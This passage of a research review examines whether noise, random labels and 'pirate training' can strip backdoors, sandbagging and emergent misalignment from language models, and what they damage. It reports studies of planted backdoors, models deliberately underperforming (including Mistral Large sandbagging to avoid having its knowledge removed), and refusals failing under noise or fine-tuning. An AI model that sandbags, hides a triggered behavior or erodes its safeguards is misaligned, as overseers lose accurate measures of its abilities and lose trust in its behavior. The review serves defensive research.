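This limits what pirate training can show about randomization, though it does show that a developer can disrupt some backdoors without knowing the trigger. Pirate training may work mainly by making large changes to the weights, in which case random targets might work too, or by replacing one habit with another, in which case random targets would lack the replacement habit. The effect of the learning rate fits the first explanation, while the return of the backdoor after normal training fits the second. The replication didn't include a run with random answers, which could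 have helped to distinguish them.

Another arbitrary treatment also uses a consistent new behavior to displace the old one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes installing a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to try to displace an unknown one, and then unlearning the second. Across 115 experiments on language-model agents, installing the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When an agent had up to four backdoors, installation erased only about 36%, but removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

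### Fifteen backdoors

After the replication, the same researchers looked for ways to make model organisms tougher, because success against a fragile one proves little. They used 15 backdoors, mostly in an 8B Llama model. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model insult the user, refuse to answer, speak Spanish, mention cats or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

Backdoors trained into all the weights survived much better than those trained in through LoRA, the small add-on described earlier. As the researchers gave LoRA more numbers to train, its backdoors became nearly as persistent. Behaviors that came only from a system prompt were the easiest to remove, and in some cases the model just learned to ignore the prompt.

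In the more resistant models, pirate training reduced the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before mathematics performance fell by 10%. This was better than mixing the original model with a destroyed one, but it would still leave a developer with a worse model that misbehaved on three-quarters of triggered prompts.

Some results were harder to interpret. Longer backdoor training had made the 70B models more resistant in the replication, but it didn't reliably do so for these 15. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant either, and changing the weight decay used during backdoor training had no noticeable effect.

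When pirate training removes a backdoor, it may simply be erasing whatever the model learned most recently, since the backdoor was learned last. To check this, the researchers trained the 8B model on the answers to MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, and at a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of the answers.

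So the effects of recent training don't always disappear. But the researchers point out that memorizing answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. A recently learned skill, such as solving difficult mathematics problems, might be more fragile, but they didn't test one.

### Reminding a model of what it could do

Pirate training lowers a model's performance, but it may suppress abilities instead of destroying them. If so, a little recovery training should bring them back. The researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, again with 15 backdoors. They first trained it on pirate answers from a smaller Llama model. Then, in a stage they call reminder training, they trained it on a few answers that the backdoored Qwen model had given to prompts without the trigger.

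The recovery training often restored performance in mathematics without bringing back much of the bad behavior. In a subset of the backdoors examined more closely, the best balance came after ten updates of 32 examples each, or 320 examples in all. Neither the disruption step nor the recovery step deliberately uses randomness, and the recovery is tiny compared with the one that Lee and colleagues gave Gemma.

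The order of the stages seems to matter. The researchers also tried training on both kinds of answers at once, with a marker on the prompts paired with the model's own answers, so that the model might keep its ability when the marker was present. This did worse than pirate training alone.

Reminder training uses the suspect model as its own teacher, so the model's answers could reintroduce the unwanted behavior. The risk was small for these backdoors because the model behaved well whenever the trigger was absent. A broad disposition such as flattery would be riskier, since it would appear in the answers themselves. Even harmless-looking answers could transmit the behavior through subliminal learning, and a capable model might do this deliberately. The researchers suggested repeating a few examples many times, which would leave less room for hidden signals, but they had not tested this defense.

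### Behavior that training never contradicts

In all these experiments, the training data leaves out the situation in which the bad behavior appears. In related experiments, researchers looked more closely at when such training changes behavior anyway. They mostly used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and no planted backdoor. They gave it one instruction during training and a conflicting one during testing.

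In one case, a model that followed instructions to answer in English or Spanish was trained only on prompts asking for English, with English answers written by another model. The training never contradicted the model's behavior, yet afterwards it answered in English even when the prompt asked for Spanish. Likewise, after training on mathematics problems with an instruction to answer correctly, it gave correct answers even when told to make a careless mistake.

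Small details of the training prompts determined whether the model followed later requests. Training on requests for plants made the model ignore a later request for animals, but training on requests for elephants didn't make it ignore a request for cats. When the training requests varied randomly among English, French and German, the model still followed a later request for Spanish. This variety seems to have kept the model responsive to the instruction.

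A simple model shows how an unused response could fade. Suppose a program predicts

output = *u* × question + *v* × flag

and the flag is 0 in every training example. The number *v* then has no effect on the training loss. If training also shrinks all weights slightly, say by 0.1% per update, *u* will recover because the data supports it, but *v* will not. After 1,000 updates *v* has fallen to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37% of its original value, and the program increasingly ignores the flag.

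Here too, shrinking alone, without randomness, could weaken a behavior. The researchers offer a similar model but doubt that it explains much. A language model has many abilities that a given set of training prompts doesn't use, and most of them didn't fade nearly as fast.

Randomness may have played a part in one version, in which the model trained on its own answers. Suppose it says "yes" to some question 70% of the time. A sampled "yes" pushes the score for "yes" up by 0.3, and a sampled "no" pushes it down by 0.7. The average push is

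0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

so at the start, nothing moves the model except the luck of the draw and any shrinking of the weights. Even so, this training sometimes changed how the model responded to the conflicting instruction. It did so less often than training on another model's answers, but it also did less damage to other abilities.

That is weak evidence that undirected movement can dislodge a behavior. The AI company Thinking Machines found that a Qwen model trained on its own answers got worse at following instructions in general, and attributed this to random variation in the updates. The behavior under study was also a form of instruction following, so its loss may just be part of that decline.

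### Noise in models that underperform on purpose

The most direct tests of randomization involve sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise should lower an honest model's scores but might raise a sandbagging model's, if it damages the mechanism for underperforming before the ability.

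They added random numbers from a bell curve to the weights, raising the noise from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps, and repeated this with five different sets of random numbers. Then they calculated

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Some of the models sandbagged because the prompt told them to. Others were password-locked, meaning that fine-tuning had taught them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. These are some of the ratios:

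| Model and test | Source of sandbagging | Ratio when trying | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | Prompt | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-7B, mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

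In the last and most realistic case, Mistral Large was instructed to do its best, but a note in the files it read said that the developers would remove its mathematical knowledge if it scored well on arithmetic. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems. With noise added, two versions of the model scored 100%, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

The ratios of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it make the effect look larger than it is. A model that scores 90% without noise can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that deliberately underperforms and scores 5% could reach 20. On multiple-choice tests, noise can also raise the ratio without revealing any ability. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it scored below 10% without noise, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. If noise damaged the model so badly that it guessed at random among four options, its score would rise to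 about 25%, for a ratio of at least 2.5.

Guessing can't explain the mathematics results, because those questions weren't multiple-choice. Tice and colleagues found that, in some cases, testing up to 100 sets of random numbers brought accuracy close to the model's normal level. Noise can therefore reveal real ability, but some of the sandbagging was shallow, since Mistral Large returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a single phrase about monitoring from its instructions.

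A small replication with Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests how noise may work in the prompted models. The model usually sandbagged by skipping its step-by-step reasoning and guessing an answer. Under noise, its accuracy rose and fell with how often it reasoned. The noise could therefore raise accuracy by disrupting the habit of answering immediately, without removing a tendency to deceive.

### When the noise test fails

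*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested noise on models that had learned to sandbag more thoroughly. One team had trained the models, and another had tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. After this contest, the researchers added noise to two sandbagging models based on a 70B Llama model. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they performed normally. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to be useful. The same researchers had typically seen a ratio of about 2 in models that sandbagged because of a prompt.

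Fine-tuning the models repeatedly on a single correct solution from another model worked much better. One model, which sandbagged broadly, then scored higher than it had with its password. The other, which sandbagged only on a hacking test, improved its score on that test by 35 percentage points. But the method requires a correct solution, and it also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points.

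A higher score after adding noise to a model's weights doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes RandOpt, a method that tries random changes to a model's weights and looks for ones that improve performance. It raised the mathematics score of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters from 39.9% to 61.2%, a ratio of 1.53, about the same as Mistral Large's. The researchers argue that such a small model is unlikely to sandbag strategically. RandOpt also improved a version of OLMo, whose developers have published its training data and code, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to hide its abilities.

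RandOpt uses randomness to generate many different changes to a model, then selects the ones that improve its benchmark score. This can work for sandbagging because the score rises when the model stops sandbagging. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no such score, because removing the backdoor doesn't visibly change how the model responds to ordinary prompts.

A precise change to the model can work much better than noise. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied models that sandbagged because of prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a method called circuit breaking. In their account, early layers encode the intention to sandbag along a single direction in the model's internal activations, and a later layer uses it. Replacing the value along that direction with an honest one, in a single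 layer, restored full ability. If a signal this narrow controls sandbagging, noise would work only when it happens to disrupt that signal.

### Noise after harmful fine-tuning

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to many malicious requests. Adding random noise to its weights reduced the harmful answers, and more noise reduced them further.

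The noise also destroyed the mathematical ability that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. At the highest noise level, accuracy in mathematics was 0.7%, so a low rate of harmful answers at that level means little. The noise test had no recovery step, so it doesn't show whether further training could have restored the mathematical ability without the harmful behavior.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Panacea, calculates a change instead of drawing one at random. During fine-tuning it finds the slope of the loss on harmful examples and uses

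change = ρ × slope / length of slope

where ρ sets the size of the change. Adding this to the weights makes the harmful examples less likely as quickly as possible for a change of that size.

Panacea's advantage over random noise can be estimated from the slope of the harmful loss. A small change to the weights affects that loss by the sum of each weight's change times its slope. Panacea's change lines up with the slope exactly. A random change of the same length is as likely to lower the loss slightly as to raise it, and with *n* weights its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √*n*. Panacea changes about 25 million weights, so its effect is about 5,000 times larger. Random noise must therefore be much larger to have the same effect on harmful answers, and at that size it damages everything else too.

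Wang and colleagues also rescaled the finished change to see how the effects varied:

| Size of change | Harmful answers | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 16.0% |
| Half | 32.9% | 17.8% |
| Normal | 20.1% | 16.7% |
| Double | 8.3% | 15.1% |
| Five times | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When Panacea's perturbation is doubled in size, the model keeps 94% of its accuracy and 19% of its harmful answers, a far better trade-off than mixing it with a destroyed model. The damage becomes severe only at five times the normal size. Moving the weights further still does more damage, but how much depends on the direction. Panacea needs harmful examples, so it can't target a behavior that the developer doesn't know about.

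### Steering the weights away from a trait

A developer who can describe a bad disposition has another option. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* proposes contrastive weight steering, which finds a direction in the weights that corresponds to a trait. For sycophancy, the researchers use a system prompt to make a model answer simple questions in a flattering way, and another to make it do the opposite. They train one copy of the model on each set of answers, without the system prompts, and calculate

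direction = weights of flattering copy − weights of opposite copy

new weights = old weights − *k* × direction

where *k* sets the strength. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels what both learned. If a certain weight rises by 0.05 in the flattering copy and by 0.04 in the other, most of the change probably comes from the shared questions and format, and only the difference of 0.01 counts.

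The method reduced sycophancy on questions very different from those used to find the direction, and it changed what the model said as well as its tone. It often carried over to new situations better than activation steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs. It also partly removed sycophancy the model had picked up while being fine-tuned on another task, and kept the benefits of that fine-tuning.

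Like pirate training, the method needs no examples of the exact situation in which a model will misbehave, but someone must name the trait and produce examples of it and its opposite. The researchers warn that the method may work only against kinds of misalignment that people can recognize. They suggest that the same directions could also help detect misalignment, because the weight changes that cause emergent misalignment tend to resemble a direction for "evil" behavior, even when the model hasn't misbehaved in a test.

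### The experiments nobody seems to have run

No published trial seems to have used random labels, shrink-and-perturb or UNDO to remove a misaligned disposition from a language model. The text models that SEAM cleaned don't generate answers, and UNDO's trials targeted skills and knowledge. UNDO would also be hard to use against an unknown backdoor, because its unlearning step needs examples of what to remove.

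Almost all the direct evidence on randomness in misbehaving language models therefore comes from adding noise without recovery training. Pirate training followed by reminder training includes both disruption and recovery, but its targets aren't random. Replacing the pirate answers with random text, and adjusting the training so that the weights moved as far as they did in pirate training, would show whether randomness adds any benefit.

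### Hidden behaviors and deep ones

The best argument for randomization is that it requires so little knowledge about the behavior. By contrast, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors by editing the weights directly, but assumes the defender knows the trigger. Panacea requires harmful examples, and weight steering requires a named trait. Someone who suspects a hidden behavior but knows nothing about it can't use any of these methods, but could still add noise or train on random targets.

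The case depends on the unwanted behavior being more fragile than the model's useful abilities, and planted behaviors may be unusually fragile. Researchers usually install them in a short burst of fine-tuning, often through a small add-on. Password-locked models may be especially easy to restore because their training still includes using the hidden ability whenever the password is present. In tests on the same 15 backdoors, adding this kind of training made the bad behavior easier to remove. This casts some doubt on the high ratios that Tice and colleagues got from their password-locked models. They acknowledge that their results might not apply to sandbagging that arises during a model's original training.

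A behavior that developed over months of training could be part of how the model does everything else. The 15-backdoor study offers a little evidence for this. The behavior was harder to remove when the trigger was an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than when it was an unrelated tag. This is probably because the model already followed such requests before the backdoor training, so the behavior could draw on a well-practiced ability.

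Suppose each round of damage leaves 90% of a model's performance and 75% of its bad behavior, as pirate training roughly did in the tougher models. If every round has the same effect, four rounds leave 66% of the performance and 32% of the behavior, and recovery training might then restore the performance without the behavior. If the behavior is instead as robust as the model's other abilities, four rounds leave 66% of both. In that case the damage achieves nothing by itself, and removing the behavior depends on whether the recovery data teaches the model something better.

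Developers can see a disposition that appears everywhere, such as flattering people in ordinary conversations, and train against it directly without randomization. A behavior that appears only in rare situations is harder to find, but it may also have fewer connections to the model's everyday abilities, which would make it easier to damage. Randomization would be most valuable against a behavior that is both rarely visible and deeply connected to the rest of the model, such as a long-term goal that the model conceals during training. None of the model organisms in these trials has a behavior close to this.

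## Collateral damage

A disruption step also damages things the developer wants to keep. Pirate training lowered some models' mathematics scores by a tenth, and UNDO left Gemma's general-knowledge score about 5% lower even after recovery. Benchmarks easily detect losses like these, but they may miss the loss of facts closely related to the removed ones, weaker refusals of dangerous requests, or a change in the model's general character.

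### Long pretraining makes a model more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether more pretraining always leads to a better final model. They took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copies with more pretraining did better before fine-tuning, but afterward the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on reasoning questions.

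To find out why, they pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights, scaled, as in UNDO, to each layer's initial random weights. They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, a standard measure of uncertainty in which a value of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 next words. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Up to a point, the noisy models still got better with more pretraining, because the underlying model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew. Beyond that point they got worse, and with more noise this happened earlier in pretraining.

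Springer and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network that learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Until the network learns a feature, the weights for it are close to zero in both layers, so noise in one layer is multiplied by almost nothing in the other. Once the network has learned the feature, each layer passes on the other's noise. In the simplest case, learning a feature of strength *s* changes the noisy network's loss by

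change in loss = (2 × *d* × γ² − *s*) × *s*

where *d* is the width of the layers and γ the size of the noise. With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the loss by 7.5, and one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, that weak feature would have been a small improvement.

In the same model, the noise on a feature grows with the square root of the feature's strength, so a strong feature loses proportionally less than a weak one. This suggests that noise would erase an unwanted behavior before the wanted abilities only if the network had learned that behavior more weakly.

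This could help explain why UNDO worked better in small models than in Gemma. The model in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Gemma-2-2B was trained on around 1,000. The researchers attribute Gemma's losses to a short recovery step, but Gemma may also have been more fragile to begin with. Larger size may offset some of this fragility, since Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

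The length of pretraining may be only one cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to another, the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. They added small amounts of noise to saved copies of several models and measured how much the predictions changed. In two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for a long time, this sensitivity stayed flat during that period and rose sharply once the rate fell. One of the two, SmolLM3-3B, also began to forget much more during fine-tuning at the same point.

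Rofin and colleagues say that they can't strictly claim causality. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and the ones pretrained longer were still more sensitive. But if it is a large part of the explanation, a developer might do better to add noise to a copy saved before the rate fell, and lower the rate during recovery. Any developer who keeps such copies could test this at fairly little expense.

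Rofin and colleagues also found that a high learning rate during fine-tuning reduces general ability more than a low one, even when both reach the same loss on the fine-tuning data. In earlier experiments, high learning rates were the ones that dislodged backdoors and reliance on misleading cues. A developer who raises the learning rate to remove a behavior should therefore expect to lose more of the model's general ability.

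### Distance, direction and flatness

After long pretraining, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so a small change to the weights does harm mainly through curvature, meaning how quickly the slope grows as the weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the approximation

damage ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature in the direction of the change

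Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, but direction can matter even more. Suppose a network has 100 independent directions, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with a curvature of 1. Moving one unit along the high-curvature direction causes damage of 50, while moving one unit in a random direction causes about 1 on average, because most of the movement is along low-curvature directions.

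A random change therefore does relatively little damage for its size. It probably also has relatively little effect on the unwanted behavior, which fits the finding that Panacea's calculated change had far more effect per unit of distance than noise did.

Watts and colleagues tried to make models less fragile by pretraining them with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each update, SAM shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training toward flatter regions of the loss. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.5 after standard pretraining but by only 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. The SAM models also degraded less when the researchers added random noise, and the gap was widest after the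 longest pretraining.

SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each update, but using it only near the end of training brought much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues trained an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters on a further 50 billion tokens, with or without SAM. The SAM version had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2, but lost 40% less performance when they rounded its weights to 4 bits.

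A developer could flatten a model in this way before disrupting it, but SAM might also protect any bad behavior the model already had. The experiments didn't test this. The curvature formula tended to overestimate the damage from larger changes, so it is a poor guide to heavy disruption.

### Noise tolerance has an edge

Perplexity rises smoothly as noise increases, but a model's answers can stay correct for a while and then fail suddenly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added increasing amounts of random noise to Qwen2.5-7B and counted correct answers. Its coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 with two units of noise, 0.74 with four, 0.45 with five and zero with six.

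A basin is the range in which performance barely changes. Larger models had wider basins. The basin of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion one, and a model with half a billion parameters had no clear basin. Basin width also varied by ability. Coding failed sooner than general knowledge in both the Qwen model and a Llama model.

Chen and colleagues also report that basins widen during pretraining, which seems to contradict Springer and colleagues. The results may differ because the teams measured different things. A model can become less certain of the right answer, which raises its perplexity, and still rank that answer first. When Chen and colleagues scored the same Qwen model by probabilities instead of correct answers, the basin disappeared and performance declined smoothly. Scoring the same saved copies of one model both ways would show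 whether this fully explains the difference.

Even if the benchmark score doesn't change after a developer adds noise, the model may be close to the point where its performance drops sharply. Further changes, such as the recovery step or rounding the weights, could push it past that point.

### Facts close to the removed ones

When developers know which examples they want to remove, they can limit the random targets to those examples, but the damage still spreads to similar ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026) showed this in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* by comparing treated models with models retrained from scratch without the removed data.

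They analyzed logistic regression, in which a model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. Training on a random label can move the weights only along the features of the example being forgotten. For one forgotten example, with all inputs scaled to length 1 and no weight decay, this means

change in another example's score = overlap × change in the forgotten example's score

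where the overlap is the cosine similarity of the two examples. If there are several forgotten examples, what counts is how much of the other example can be built out of their features.

Suppose the model gives the correct label of the forgotten example a score of 4, or a probability of 98%. Fresh random labels are right half the time, so training on them gradually pulls the score toward 0, or 50%. A retained example with a score of 3 starts at 95%. If its overlap with the forgotten example is 0.8, its score falls by 3.2 to −0.2 and its probability to 45%, so the model now gets it wrong. With an overlap of 0.1, the score falls only to 2.6 and the probability to 93%.

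A recovery step repairs only part of the damage. Dolgova and Stich prove that, under idealized conditions, training on all the retained data brings the model back into agreement with a retrained one on those examples, but not on new inputs that resemble the forgotten ones. Suppose a new input is an equal blend of a retained example that scores 4 and the forgotten example, which a retrained model would score at 2. The retrained model gives the blend a 3. The treated model scores the forgotten half at 0, so it gives the blend a 2. Training on the retained examples doesn't correct this, because they contain no information about what the forgotten half should score.

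The harm comes from targets that don't match what a retrained model would predict. Gradient ascent causes the same kind of local damage as random labels, though it uses none. MaxEnt's uniform targets, which are the average of many random draws, should cause it too.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers made a network forget the digit 9, either with random labels or with gradient ascent. The digits that the network represented most like 9s lost the most accuracy. They then had a CIFAR-100 classifier forget half of its photographs of couches:

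| Treatment | All test photos | Retained couches | Forgotten couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without them | 72.1% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuning on retained photos | 67.6% | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |
| Random labels | 67.9% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Local teacher | 70.8% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

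The goal is to match the first row. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would differ without the forgotten data, seems almost harmless across all the test photos, but it got a quarter of the retained couches wrong. Random labels did less harm to the retained couches, though they lowered accuracy on them by seven points more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The lower overall accuracy with random labels probably comes from the fine-tuning, which lowered it about as much on its own.

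Dolgova and Stich's own method, the local teacher, uses a small network's predictions as targets in place of random labels. They train this network on the retained photos that most resemble the forgotten ones. When they trained it on randomly chosen photos instead, accuracy on the forgotten couches fell to 20.0%, below the 47.4% of a retrained model. In this setting, random targets are easier to produce than the teacher's predictions, but they work less well.

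### Predicting damage, and separating it from change

Some of this damage is predictable before anyone changes the model. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) divided Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 small sets of passages to forget. They removed each set from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent and two gentler methods, then measured how much perplexity rose on the forgotten passages and on others. For Llama with gradient ascent, it rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on others from the same topic, and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for every model and method, although the gentler methods did far less damage.

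Next, they trained simple statistical models to predict how much of the forgetting would spread to another set of passages. The most useful inputs were comparisons between the two sets, such as closeness in meaning and shared vocabulary. For Llama with gradient ascent, the best predictor explained about 71% of the variation on a topic absent from its training data.

Su and colleagues didn't test random labels, though Dolgova and Stich's results suggest that the same clues would help with those too. The method can't help someone who adds noise to remove an unknown backdoor, because there are no passages to compare.

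Measuring damage afterwards is also difficult, because some changes are improvements. *Not All Change Is Damage* addresses this problem in models that undergo further fine-tuning after unlearning. Suppose learning a new task raises a model's confidence in some correct answer from 60% to 70%. A test that compares the model with its old outputs counts that ten-point increase as damage. The paper's method instead applies the same weight update to a reference model and compares the two afterwards. If the reference also moves to 70%, the measured damage is zero.

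A defense trained against the old outputs limited relearning but made the model worse at new tasks. Training against the updated reference limited relearning about as much, and accuracy on new tasks was on average 3.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary unlearning.

To isolate the damage caused by randomization, a researcher could compare the recovered model with a copy that had the same recovery training but no randomization. A model that relearns a bad behavior slowly after randomization may have become slow to learn anything, so a relearning test needs to be paired with a test of how quickly the model learns a harmless new task.

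### Whether noise breaks refusals first

Developers teach language models to refuse dangerous requests late in training, with far less data than they use for pretraining. If noise first erases what a model learned late and narrowly, it could remove this safeguard before it removes a hidden bad behavior.

Some evidence suggests that refusals can survive randomization. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin", a region around a safety-trained model's weights in which random changes leave its refusals intact. The basin appeared with two ways of judging harmful answers and two sets of test prompts. Chen and colleagues found that refusals withstood about as much noise as general knowledge did in their Llama and Qwen models, but clearly less in a Mistral model.

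*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that the basin has a sharp edge. Refusals continue as the weights move away from their original values, then fail almost completely over a short further distance. One large step may therefore cross the edge where several small ones would not, which is a problem for methods that rely on a single large disruption.

In 2025, Shahani and co-authors added Gaussian noise to the internal activations of several openly available models. This made harmful answers up to 27% more common but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Models with more thorough safety training were no better protected. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists noise in weights or activations, rounding and hardware faults among the ordinary disturbances that can weaken safety behavior.

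The recovery step may weaken refusals more than the noise does. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) points out that random changes inside the basin leave safety intact, but fine-tuning moves the weights outside it. Chen and colleagues cite a case where one pass of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers raised Llama2-7B's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Recovery data therefore needs examples of refusals as well as helpful answers.

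Noise can also reduce unwanted behavior. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, it brought out the full ability of a model that was underperforming without having been told to. In the Panacea experiments, it reduced harmful answers in a model that had recently learned to give them. In both cases, the unwanted behavior was narrow and had been learned late. Noise plausibly tends to remove weakly entrenched behavior, good or bad. But recently memorized benchmark answers survived pirate training quite well, so recency alone doesn't make a behavior weak.

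A direct test would put a hidden bad behavior and ordinary refusals in the same model, add more and more noise, and record which fails first. No published study seems to have done this. The result would probably depend on how the experimenters installed the bad behavior.

Developers know about refusals, so they can teach them again if noise weakens them. But a model may also have good dispositions that nobody has listed, such as admitting a mistake in an unusual situation. Noise could weaken these without any test detecting the change, and recovery data would restore them only by luck.

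### Wrong answers can change a model's character

Random targets carry a risk that noise doesn't, because they train the model to give wrong answers. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior is called emergent misalignment.

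In one control experiment, the insecure code stayed the same, but the user asked for it for a class on computer security. Training on this version didn't produce the broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The misalignment seems to depend on what kind of character would give such an answer to such a request.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) also found that training a model on wrong advice in fields such as health and car maintenance produced broad misalignment. After such training, a pattern in the model's activations, which the researchers call a "toxic persona", became more active. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it.

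This suggests that random wrong answers would be less dangerous than plausible harmful ones. Suppose each piece of harmful advice pushes the model one unit toward the toxic persona, for a total of 400 units after 400 examples. If each random answer is equally likely to push the model one unit toward or away from the persona, the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical total is √400, or 20 units.

The pushes from random targets may not cancel completely, though. Random answers are still consistently unhelpful, so a model could learn to be careless or evasive in general. The form of the random target probably matters too. A confident wrong dose for a medicine sounds like something a character would say, even if a computer picked the number at random, whereas a string of unrelated words doesn't.

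There seems to be no published comparison of random and plausible wrong answers to the same questions. The closest is in OpenAI's study, which tried both obviously and subtly wrong answers and found that both caused broad misalignment. But even the obviously wrong answers were advice that someone wrote to be wrong in a particular way, so they differ from random ones. A direct comparison would need only one set of questions and two sets of answers, and it would be useful to anyone planning to use random targets on a language model.

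Emergent misalignment is usually easy to reverse, at least on the surface. OpenAI's researchers restored normal behavior by training on a few hundred good examples, even when the examples came from a different field, and Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A recovery step involves far more training than that, so it would probably remove most of the misalignment caused by a brief disruption step.

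Standard tests could miss some of the collateral damage. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment that had almost vanished on standard questions still appeared when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data. A developer who trains a model on random targets should therefore also test it with prompts that resemble the ones used in that training.

### Selectivity

A removal method is useful only if the unwanted behavior breaks sooner than the wanted ones, or returns more slowly. If *b* is the share of bad behavior that remains and *p* the share of performance, one way to measure this is

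selectivity = log *b* / log *p*

A mixture of the original model and a destroyed one has *b* = *p*, so its selectivity is 1. Repeating a treatment doesn't change its selectivity if it has the same effect each time. Pirate training left the tougher models with about 75% of the bad behavior and 90% of their mathematics performance, a selectivity of 2.7. Panacea at double strength left 19% and 94% respectively, a selectivity of about 27, but it requires harmful examples. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, and the measure breaks down when a treatment doesn't reduce performance.

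Selectivity depends on which wanted quality *p* refers to. Suppose noise leaves a model with 95% of its general knowledge, 60% of its refusals and 70% of a backdoor. Theselectivity is 7 relative to knowledge but only 0.7 relative to refusals. A developer who tested only knowledge would therefore approve a treatment that had made the model less safe.

The evidence points to several influences on selectivity:

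| Influence | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Changing weights that matter mainly for the unwanted behavior | Raises it, often greatly, but usually requires examples of that behavior |
| A narrow or weakly learned bad behavior | Raises it |
| A bad behavior that shares features with wanted ones | Lowers it |
| Long pretraining | Probably lowers it, because wanted abilities become more fragile |
| Flatter pretraining or a larger model | Unclear, because both may protect bad behavior as well |
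| Targets close to what a retrained model would predict | Raises it, by sparing similar examples |
| Recovery data that covers every wanted behavior, including refusals | Raises it |
| Recovery data or a teacher that carries the unwanted behavior | Lowers it |

Disruption and recovery can differ in selectivity. If noise leaves 50% of both performance and bad behavior, its selectivity is 1. If recovery then brings performance back to 95% but bad behavior only to 60%, the selectivity of the whole treatment rises to about 10, entirely because of the recovery step. SEAM showed this pattern in image classifiers. Training on random labels lowered accuracy and attack success almost together, and training on clean images then restored mainly the accuracy.
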